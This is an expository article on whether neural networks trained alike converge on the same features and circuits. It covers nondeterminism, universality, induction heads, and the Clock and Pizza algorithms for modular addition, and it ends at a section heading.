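# Divergent features and algorithms in neural networks trained with the same architecture and data

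## What it means for two networks trained alike to learn the same thing

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the layout of the computation, and training then sets the weights. Training feeds example data through the network over many steps, each time shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because the weights start out random and the data comes in random order, two runs with the same architecture and data end with different weights, often at nearly the same accuracy. How much else differs is an open question. The two networks may do the same computation with its parts arranged differently, or they may solve the task in different ways.

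Most of the work on this question comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations a person can follow. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, describe its aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode would. Researchers usually work on one network at a time, and a second network trained the same way might have given a different result.

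### Weights, activations, features and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers contain several heads, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Feed-forward layers process each token position separately. The model then converts the final residual stream into a probability for each possible next token.

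The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes from an input, change with every text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) write the activation of one neuron in a feed-forward layer as σ(w·x + b), where x is the normalised residual stream, w the neuron's input weights, b a constant and σ a simple nonlinear function. The neuron multiplies this activation by a vector of output weights and adds the result to the stream. Researchers can therefore study a neuron through the inputs that activate it or through the effect of its output weights on later layers.

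A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that the text is medical or that the previous token contains a comma. Some neurons track a single feature, but many respond to several unrelated ones, as Bereska and Gavves explain. Researchers therefore now mostly look for features as directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A common way to search for them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Some features need more than one direction, such as the circular representations of the days of the week that Bereska and Gavves cite.

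A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. In the induction circuit, one attention head reads the token just before each position, and a second head uses the result to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, this circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace".

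### What a training run leaves to chance

Software generates random numbers from a starting number called the seed. In a typical language-model run, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. Some training methods make other random choices, such as whether to flip an image, and a seed determines these too.

Hardware adds a source of variation that no seed controls. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum across thousands of lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware.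 *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a training run designed to be auditable, therefore treats repeatability on one machine and agreement across GPU models as separate standards, since a run can be perfectly repeatable on its own machine and still give different results on another model of GPU.

The effect is tiny at first: Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. They could switch the variation off, which reduced speed by about 15%, but could not control it with a random seed. Training amplifies such differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, held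 everything else constant and saw the weights of GPU runs diverge within 100 steps, whereas CPU runs still had identical weights after 10,000 steps. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training one small network 1,000 times without forcing deterministic operations produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

### Five degrees of relatedness

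Language models go through a long phase of training on general text, called pretraining, and then a shorter phase, called post-training, that shapes them into assistants and teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Two models can share all, part, or none of this training.

| Degree | What the two models share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Every weight, bit for bit | Nothing in the weights |
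| Sibling | One pretraining run | Later training only |
| Same-seed rerun | Architecture, data, initial weights and data order | Hardware and software effects during a separate run |
| Twin | Architecture and data | A separate run, usually with a different seed |
| Unrelated model | Neither a training run nor the full combination of architecture and data | Data, architecture or both |

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) orders pairs of models by shared ancestry in the same way. It calls siblings "MZ twins", after monozygotic human twins, and twins "same-recipe pairs". Its "cross-recipe pairs", which have the same architecture but different pretraining data, are a mild case of unrelated models.

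Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its own seed. After post-training, the reruns agreed with the original on which harmful requests to refuse only slightly more than twins did, and much less than siblings did, even though the reruns matched the original's recipe down to the random numbers. The experiment covers one seed of one small model and one kind of behaviour, but it fits the hardware results. Once the weights have diverged, a shared seed does little to keep the networks alike, whereas siblings start post-training from identical weights.

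Exact copies of a language model can return different outputs for the same prompt, because settings meant to make the model deterministic can fail in practice, as *Reproducible by Seed?* describes. A difference between two outputs is therefore weak evidence that two networks differ.

### Four senses of "the same"

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses in which two networks can be alike. Networks are functionally alike if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and algorithmically alike if they compute those outputs by the same steps. They are representationally alike if their activations contain the same information, such as the position of each token in the text. They are alike in implementation if individual neurons or heads in one network do the same specialised jobs as neurons or heads in the other.

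Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the algorithmic sense with sorting. Two programs can sort a list of distinct numbers in different ways. One scans the list for the smallest number, moves it to the output and repeats. The other counts, for each number, how many others are smaller, and uses the count to place the number. On the list 3, 1, 2, the scanning program outputs 1, then 2, then 3. The counting program finds two smaller numbers for 3, none for 1 and one for 2, so it places them third, first and second. The programs give the same output for every such list, so they are functionally the same. Their algorithms differ, and so does the information they hold while running, since only the counting program ever has every number's rank in memory.

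The counting program could instead store the sum of the first two counts in one memory cell and their difference in another. It would still follow the same counting procedure, and anyone could recover both counts from the two cells, but neither cell would hold a single count as in the original. The two versions compute the same function with the same algorithm and store the same information, but their implementations differ.

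Gurnee and colleagues note that each of the four senses is a matter of degree; two networks may match exactly or share only a loose statistical pattern. The representational sense must also be measured carefully. Researchers often test it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. According to Bereska and Gavves, a probe's success may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network represents.

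In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what makes two circuits "the same" and adds considerations that the four senses leave out, including when a component forms during training and where it sits in the network. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia language models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size. The heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps regardless of seed, but their location varied more. In the smallest model, they usually formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the result does not establish that they play the same role in the models' predictions.

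### Why raw weights do not line up

The obvious way to compare two networks is to subtract one set of weights from the other. This fails even when the networks compute exactly the same thing. A network with a single hidden layer of two units computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the units' input weights and a₁ and a₂ their output weights. The output is a sum, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Exchanging the two units, each with all its weights, leaves f unchanged for every input. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits Hecht-Nielsen with this observation in 1990; mathematicians call it a permutation symmetry.

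A textbook, *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023), has a convenient example. The task, XOR, is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. With ReLU(z) standing for z when z is positive and 0 when it is not, the network

ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

solves it. Input (1, 0) gives 0 + 1 = 1, and input (1, 1) gives 0 + 0 = 0. The first unit has input weights (−1, 1), the second has (1, −1), and both output weights are 1. After a swap, the first unit has (1, −1) and the second (−1, 1). Every input weight has changed sign, so a number-by-number comparison would rate the two networks as opposites, though they compute one function. Averaging them is worse: all the input weights become 0 and the averaged network outputs 0 for everything.

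Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a transformer's feed-forward layers have far more than ten units. Attention heads pose the same problem because, as Trott points out, the standard architecture doesn't assign a particular job to the first head of a layer. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists other changes that leave every output the same. In a ReLU network, for example, one can double a unit's input weights and halve its output weights, or split one unit into duplicates that share its work.

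Residual streams can also differ by a rotation, because the architecture gives the stream's individual coordinates no special role, apart from details such as normalisation, whereas the nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately. If we rotate the stream and adjust every layer that reads from it or adds to it to match, the outputs stay the same but each coordinate represents something different.

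Two networks with different weights may really be different. XOR also has the solution ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which adds the inputs and subtracts a penalty when the total passes 1. Like the textbook's solution, it is right on all four inputs of the task. But at (½, ½), which the task never uses, it gives 1 and the textbook's network gives 0, so no reordering can turn one into the other. Training produces both kinds of difference. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random initial weights and obtained six distinct solutions, in two families that compute different functions.

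Theiss and colleagues then compared hidden layers using a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs. This table does not depend on the order of the units. But they constructed wider networks that compute exactly the same function and have nearly unrelated tables, and others that compute different functions and have closely matching tables. It is therefore risky to infer from the similarity of activations whether two networks share a computation. These results come from one-hidden-layer networks, some of which the team altered deliberately. The risk is smaller if training favours small weights, because the team proved that, under certain conditions, all the smallest-weight versions of a network have the same table.

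### Strong and weak universality

The hypothesis that different networks learn the same internals is called universality. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality is the claim that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that networks share a family of possible features and circuits, of which each run learns some. If the weak version holds, a researcher who knows the family knows what a new network may contain, but still has to examine the network to find which members it learned, because the selection is somewhat arbitrary. Bereska and Gavves describe weak universality more loosely, as convergence on analogous solutions under common principles, which makes it easier to satisfy.

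Neither claim requires the two networks to have the same weights or to have their units in the same order. But solving the same task is not enough for strong universality. The two XOR solutions give the same outputs on all four inputs, but the hidden units respond to the difference of the inputs in one network and to their sum in the other.

Gurnee and colleagues studied networks that differ only in seed. They assumed that a new seed is the smallest change one can make, so the similarity of these networks gives a rough upper bound on the similarity of networks that differ more. Siblings and same-seed reruns are more closely related than these twins, but twins remain the natural test of what architecture and data alone determine. If strong universality fails between twins, it is unlikely to hold between models of different size or training data.

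Whether networks trained alike learn the same thing affects how interpretability researchers should work. If the same circuits recur, months of work on one small network can help explain many others. Olah and colleagues, who proposed this hypothesis in 2020, imagined a "periodic table" of visual features. If most circuits are peculiar to one run, Chughtai and colleagues would have researchers shift to automated methods that they can apply directly to the models that matter. Trott considers the objection that such automation would make the question unimportant, since researchers could analyse each new model afresh, and replies that they would still need a theory of what makes two models alike, if only to make sense of the separate results. The same need arises with a single probe, which picks out a direction in the activations of the network it was trained on. Before using it on a second network,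 researchers have to know whether that network represents the same property, and in which direction.

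## The view that networks trained alike converge on the same features and circuits

Researchers who expect convergence would say that the second network very probably represents the property too. On their view, the task and the data largely determine which features and circuits are worth learning, so a new seed changes where a feature appears in the network but not the feature itself. Chughtai and colleagues call this strong universality. The idea predates today's language models, and its early evidence comes from image classifiers.

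### From matched neurons to a "periodic table"

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained the same image classifier four times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the initial weights. The four networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The team ran the same images through all four and, for each unit in one network, found the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

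Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network, but 17% of the units in the first layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. A unit without a partner may still represent something both networks learned. For example, one network might cover the variety of human faces with six units and another with five, which leaves one unit over. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of a few units in the other network. About five units were enough for a fair prediction in the first layer, and two or three in the second. In the deeper layers, even sums with no limit on the number of units predicted poorly, and the team could not say why. They concluded that the networks share small groups of dimensions, that the individual units spanning those dimensions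 differ, and that each network also learns some rare features of its own.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their best example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges in one orientation. They found curve detectors in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet), and they saw a few simple features recur in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's objects. They also worked out the curve detector circuit in InceptionV1 from the network's weights. Each curve detector receives strong positive input from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, at points along the curve, and negative input from detectors of the opposite orientation.

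Olah and colleagues thought their hoped-for "periodic table" depended on the strongest form of universality. If universality mostly failed, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. They called their own evidence "anecdotal". They also recognized that correlation is a weak test of whether two features are the same, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector are different features but respond to many of the same photographs. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. They concern image networks, and their clearest matches come from early layers.

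### Why training might lead to one solution

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that networks with different architectures, training goals and even kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of the reality that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

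The data all come from the same world, and every example and task rules out some ways of representing it. Few representations work for many tasks at once, so a network that must perform more tasks has fewer options. Larger networks should also be more likely to converge. If a best representation exists, two small networks may be unable to express it and learn different approximations, whereas two large ones can both learn it. Huh and colleagues argue that training also favours simple solutions, even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and that this bias grows with size, which would make large networks less likely to reach the right outputs in different, needlessly complicated ways.

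Networks trained alike meet the conditions of Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence better than the models it was written for, because they have the same architecture and data. But the argument is much weaker for a small network with a single task, and Huh and colleagues exempt narrow, special-purpose systems from it. Chughtai and colleagues found only weak universality in small networks trained on group composition, a generalised form of addition.

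Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another. They then compared language models with image models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in the image model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. They scored each pair of models by the share of neighbours the two lists had in common. The score was higher for language models that were better at predicting text, but it reached only 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten neighbours, that is an average of 1.6 in common, compared with about 0.1 for two unrelated models choosing from 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

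They also sketch a proof for an idealised case. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, such a network approaches

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where f(a) is the vector that represents observation a, P(a) is how often a occurs and P(a, b) how often a and b occur near each other. The right-hand side depends only on the data. If pictures and sentences were both perfect one-to-one records of the same events, the probabilities would match, and networks trained on either would end with the same table of dot products. Real captions leave most of a picture out, so the proof doesn't carry over directly, although longer captions did give higher scores.

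Even in the ideal case, the result is weaker than strong universality. Rotating all the vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks could satisfy the equation without sharing a single neuron. Theiss and colleagues also showed, with their small constructed networks, that networks with matching similarity tables can perform different computations.

### What the critics found in the measurements

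Several papers from 2026 question how much convergence similarity scores show. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways a score can rise without any real similarity. The first comes from width, because many scores are built on the covariance between two models' activations. For unrelated representations with d₁ and d₂ standardised dimensions, measured on n inputs, the expected squared size of that covariance is d₁d₂/(n − 1), which grows as models get wider. The second comes from depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best pair, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score.

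Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that captions no longer belong to their pictures, and recompute the score many times. They count a score as similarity only to the extent that it exceeds what shuffling usually produces. On 204 pairs of image and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models from 0.86 to 0.45 when they used CKA, a common score that compares all the distances between inputs at once. With a nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models come to agree on which inputs are close to one another, and that there is little evidence for agreement on the overall geometry. They call this a refinement of the hypothesis, which seems fair, since Huh and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour score for their main results.

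In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, while trained ones had only 0.612. Much of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their architecture, and by this measure training made the models less alike. The paper interprets its results to mean that language models represent their inputs in a shared way but reason about them differently. The baseline is a problem for the convergence hypothesis, especially for networks trained alike. Since these networks have identical architectures, a high similarity score between them means little without the score of an untrained pair for comparison.

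Two further objections concern what networks are supposed to converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the "Platonic object" that models approach is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on covariance cannot settle what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem: if a state occurs for both dogs and fur, its occurrence alone does not tell us whether it stands for dogs, fur or either. The fur detector in *Zoom In* raised the same problem.

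### Induction heads

A circuit that recurs across networks is better evidence of convergence than similar geometry, because researchers can test a circuit by removing it. The best-known example in language models is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that predicts "Lovelace" after "Ada" if "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in the text. The circuit relies on attention, in which each head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, then reads mostly from positions whose keys match the query.

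The head in the earlier layer records the preceding token at each position, so the key at "Lovelace" encodes that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the query of the later layer's head matches that key, and the head copies "Lovelace" into the prediction. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training. It normally needs two layers because the later head uses the earlier head's output.

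Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and tested their attention heads on random tokens repeated in the same order. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and made that token more likely as the next prediction. Multi-layer models of every size formed induction heads abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and in the same window became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models showed neither change, but they also improved when the team altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token, which removes the need for a second layer.

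In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of this ability. For the large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, some of them based on 15 snapshots of training. They also defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated text, so they showed that this behaviour recurs in large models, while the step-by-step mechanism was worked out in small ones. The 34 models differ mainly in size and design. The study thus gives good reason to expect induction heads in both twins, but little evidence about how many each will have or what each head will contribute.

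### Four seeds of one small language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs of a two-layer, attention-only transformer with 3 million weights, each with its own initial weights and data order. They perturbed the weights of each attention head and checked whether the changes that hurt the model overall also hurt its prediction of a particular token. If so, the head supports that prediction; if such changes tend to help the prediction, the head suppresses it. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets 16 numbers, one per head. The team then mapped the tokens with UMAP, which places items with similar numbers close together.

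The four maps look much alike. Each is long and thin, with the tokens that most heads support at one end and those that most heads suppress at the other. Word beginnings, word endings and repeated sequences occupy similar regions in every seed, and the repeated sequences form a separate layer along one side. All four maps also have what Wang and colleagues call a "spacing fin", a protrusion made of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces and line breaks. Longer runs lie further out on the fin, which suggests that the model counts the tokens in a run, although Wang and colleagues do not explain how.

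The fin develops differently across seeds. A cluster of spacing tokens breaks away from the body during training in only the first two seeds. The seeds also differ in which heads perform induction. The table lists each head by layer and number, counting from zero. Wang and colleagues count current-token heads, which attend to the token at their own position, as part of the circuit.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
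|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Differences in head numbering don't matter, because reordering the heads in a layer doesn't change the network. But seeds 1 and 4 have two induction heads while seeds 2 and 3 have one, and reordering can't remove that difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the overall organisation partly to architecture and data, and the assignment of heads to chance. Their evidence covers one very small model, whose tokenizer makes separate space tokens unusually common, and they examined seeds 2 to 4 less closely than seed 1. The maps show only which heads matter for which tokens, so two networks with the same map could still combine their heads differently.

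### Features that correspond across language models

For larger models, the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared eight pairs of models, including Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. They fed the same text to both models and matched each latent in one model's SAE to the latent in the other's with the most correlated activations. They then discarded latent pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, and those whose most strongly activating examples had no word in common.

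They then measured how similarly the paired latents are arranged in the two models. Each latent has a direction in its model's activation space, which is the vector the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the latent is active. One score measures whether the distances between every two directions in the first model rank in a similar order to the distances between their partners in the second. If "king" is closer to "queen" than to "rain" in one model, the same should hold in the other. The other score measures how well linear maps can align the two sets of directions. Rotating either model's space changes neither score.

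Lan and colleagues report high similarity between middle layers, well above that of random pairings of the same latents. They claim only that even if two models learn different features, the spaces those features span may be related by a simple transformation. Such a relation would help anyone who wants to transfer a direction from one model to another. The result does not show that the models have the same features, because the comparison leaves out latents without a good partner, and this filtering raised the scores. An unpaired latent may not reflect a difference between the models, since two SAEs trained on the same network also learn partly different dictionaries.

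These studies, from curve detectors to SAE latents, show that broad organisation and some mechanisms recur across networks. But two networks could represent the same inputs as similar, both contain induction heads, and still reach a particular answer by different steps. None of the studies traced and compared a complete computation in two networks trained alike, which requires a task small enough for researchers to work out the whole algorithm. Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, is such a task.

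## The view that they can learn different algorithms, tested on modular addition

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p = 12, so a nine-hour shift that starts at 5 ends at 2, because 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. Because researchers can test a network on every possible input, modular addition has become the main task for testing the view that networks can solve the same problem equally well with different algorithms.

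Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59, which gives 3,481 pairs of numbers. Each network trained on 80% of the pairs, and the team kept only networks that answered all of the other 20% correctly. In these networks they found two algorithms that they could write out in full, the Clock and the Pizza, as well as solutions they could not yet explain. They concluded that small changes to a network's settings or initial weights can change the algorithm it learns.

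### Numbers on a circle

A network first turns each number into a learned vector, its embedding. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, the embeddings contain circles. For a suitable pair of directions, the number a lies at

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p,

where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, w is 30° and the numbers lie on an ordinary clock face. With k = 5, each number lies five hours on from the one before, so the same twelve points appear in a different order. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies. Circles suit the task because adding p to a number leads back to the same point, just as it leaves the remainder unchanged. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular embeddings as a robust regularity and cites seven earlier studies of modular addition that found them.

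### The Clock adds angles

Zhong and colleagues credit the Clock to Nanda and colleagues, who reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer in 2023. The algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. On the 12-hour dial, 5 lies at 150° and 9 at 270°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which lands on hour 2.

The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to add the angles with the formulas

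cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then compares the resulting point with the point of each candidate answer c, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The score of c is

cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 5 + 9, the right answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, directly opposite 2 on the dial, scores −1. The network picks the answer with the highest score.

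The formulas require the network to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. A feed-forward layer cannot do this directly, because it takes weighted sums and applies ReLU. Attention can, because a head multiplies the information it copies by a weight that depends on the input.

### The Pizza averages the points

The Pizza doesn't need that multiplication. It takes the midpoint of the two numbers' points, which is

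cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite if the factor in front is negative. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. On the dial, 5 and 9 are four hours apart, and their midpoint is 0.5 from the centre, towards hour 7.

The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the answer, so pairs with the same answer can have midpoints in opposite directions. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 5 + 9 both give 2, but the first midpoint points towards hour 1 and the second towards hour 7. Doubling the angle gives hour 2 in both cases, since hour 14 is also hour 2. In general, all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The region nearest to each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza, which gives the algorithm its name.

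A network can double an angle with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t for every angle t. Two ReLU units produce an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). After doubling, the Pizza scores each answer c as the Clock does, except that the midpoint's distance from the centre remains as a factor:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 5 + 9, the Pizza algorithm gives the answer 2 a score of 0.5, while the Clock algorithm gives it 1. Both rank 2 first, but the Pizza's lead over the neighbouring answers is half as large as the Clock's.

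The right answer's lead can disappear. The numbers 3 and 9 are opposite each other on the dial, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, even though 3 + 9 ends at 12 and 2 + 8 ends at 10. The Clock still gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases.

A circle with twice the frequency can fill this gap. On that circle, 3 moves to hour 6 and 9 moves to hour 18, which is also hour 6, so the midpoint lies at hour 6 at full distance. The opposite point is hour 12, the right answer. Zhong and colleagues found companion circles that work this way, adding the score −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)). The companions helped early in training but contributed little by the end, when the network relied mainly on three circles that were weak on different pairs.

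With p = 59, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, but numbers 29 apart come close. Their midpoint is 0.03 from the centre of the circle with k = 1 and 0.999 from the centre of the circle with k = 2. Extra frequencies also help the Clock, because on a single circle of 59 points the answers next to the right one score 0.994 against 1, and a second circle can move those neighbours far from the right answer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their main Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4%. Their main Clock network reached 100% with three.

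### How Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart

Both algorithms can reach perfect accuracy, so the team compared the scores the networks gave to possible answers. The main Pizza network has constant attention, meaning each head gives every position the same weight whatever the input numbers are. The main Clock network is a standard transformer, which learns its attention weights.

Their measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The gradient for a is the direction in which changing a's embedding raises the score fastest, and the gradient for b is defined the same way. Gradient symmetricity is the average similarity of the two directions, and 1 means they always agree. In the Pizza they agree because the score depends only on the sum of the embeddings. In a Clock with one circle they point at the angles w(c−b)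 and w(c−a), which generally differ. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the standard transformer 0.33.

Distance irrelevance measures whether the right answer's score depends on a − b, as the factor in the Pizza's formula implies. Zhong and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference, measured how much the right answer's score varied within each group, averaged this over all groups and divided by the variation across all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost entirely determines the score. The constant-attention network had a value of 0.17 and the standard transformer 0.85, and typical Pizzas fall between 0 and 0.4. When the team isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza's formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock's for 75%.

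To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues added a setting called the attention rate. A rate of 0 gives constant attention, a rate of 1 gives ordinary learned attention, and values in between mix the two. They trained many one-layer transformers with random attention rates and widths from 32 to 512, then plotted both measures used to tell the algorithms apart. Networks with low attention rates mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with high rates mostly learned the Clock. The boundary was sharp and nearly straight, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate before the Clock became more common. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width benefits the linear layers more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers at any width.

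These phase diagrams include only runs whose embeddings form clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these to later work.

Many networks also run several computations at once. A typical Pizza network runs one copy of the algorithm per circle and adds the scores, so that one copy can correct another's errors. Because the measures change continuously near the boundary, Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a standard transformer that later faded.

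### The Pizza's middle layer as numerical integration

The formula |cos t| − |sin t| only roughly approximates cos 2t, the cosine of the doubled angle. For hour 7 it gives 0.37, where the exact value is 0.5. Trained networks do much better by combining many neurons. One network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 for a single circle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how this works in transformers with constant attention in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*.

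Each neuron belongs mainly to one circle and has a preferred direction φ on it. If the midpoint lies in direction t, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(t − φ)), so it is most active when t = φ and inactive when the two directions are more than 90° apart. Its output weights follow cos(wc − 2φ), so they are largest for answers at twice its preferred angle. The doubling therefore comes from how each neuron's input and output weights match.

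A layer of twelve neurons, one pointing to each hour, is enough to show the effect. For 5 + 9, the midpoint lies towards hour 7 at distance 0.5 from the centre. The neuron at hour 7 has activation 0.5, those at 6 and 8 have 0.43, those at 5 and 9 have 0.25, and the rest have 0. Each neuron adds most to the score of the answer at twice its hour, which is 2 for the neuron at 7, 12 and 4 for those at 6 and 8, and 10 and 6 for those at 5 and 9. Summed over the layer, the scores follow a cosine that peaks at the right answer, 2, which scores 0.68, while 1 and 3 score 0.59 and 8 scores −0.68.

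With more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over all directions,

∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − wc),

and since 2t equals w(a+b), the right-hand side is two thirds of the Clock's score. Multiplying it by the midpoint's distance from the centre gives the Pizza's. Yip and colleagues therefore describe the layer as doing numerical integration, with each neuron supplying one rectangle of the area under a curve. In the network they studied most closely, the sum differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the circle. They also derived a guarantee from the weights alone, without running all the inputs. It is much looser, allowing errors of 48% to 70%, but it shows that the explanation captures something about the mechanism that holds for every input.

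They then found that the Clock's formula explained 98% of the variation in this constant-attention network's overall scores, and the Pizza's formula explained 86%. For the part of the scores that comes from the absolute values, the order reversed, with 99% for the Pizza and 85% for the Clock. Each neuron also responds weakly to a circle with twice its main frequency, which adds a score proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), the same formula as that of the companion circles. This addition is largest where the Pizza is weakest. If it had half the Pizza's strength, for example, the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) would vary between 0.5 and 0.75 instead of between 0 and 1, and the total would look much more like a Clock. Researchers who look only at a network's scores can therefore mistake one that averages and doubles for one that multiplies.

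### How much remains when only the seed changes

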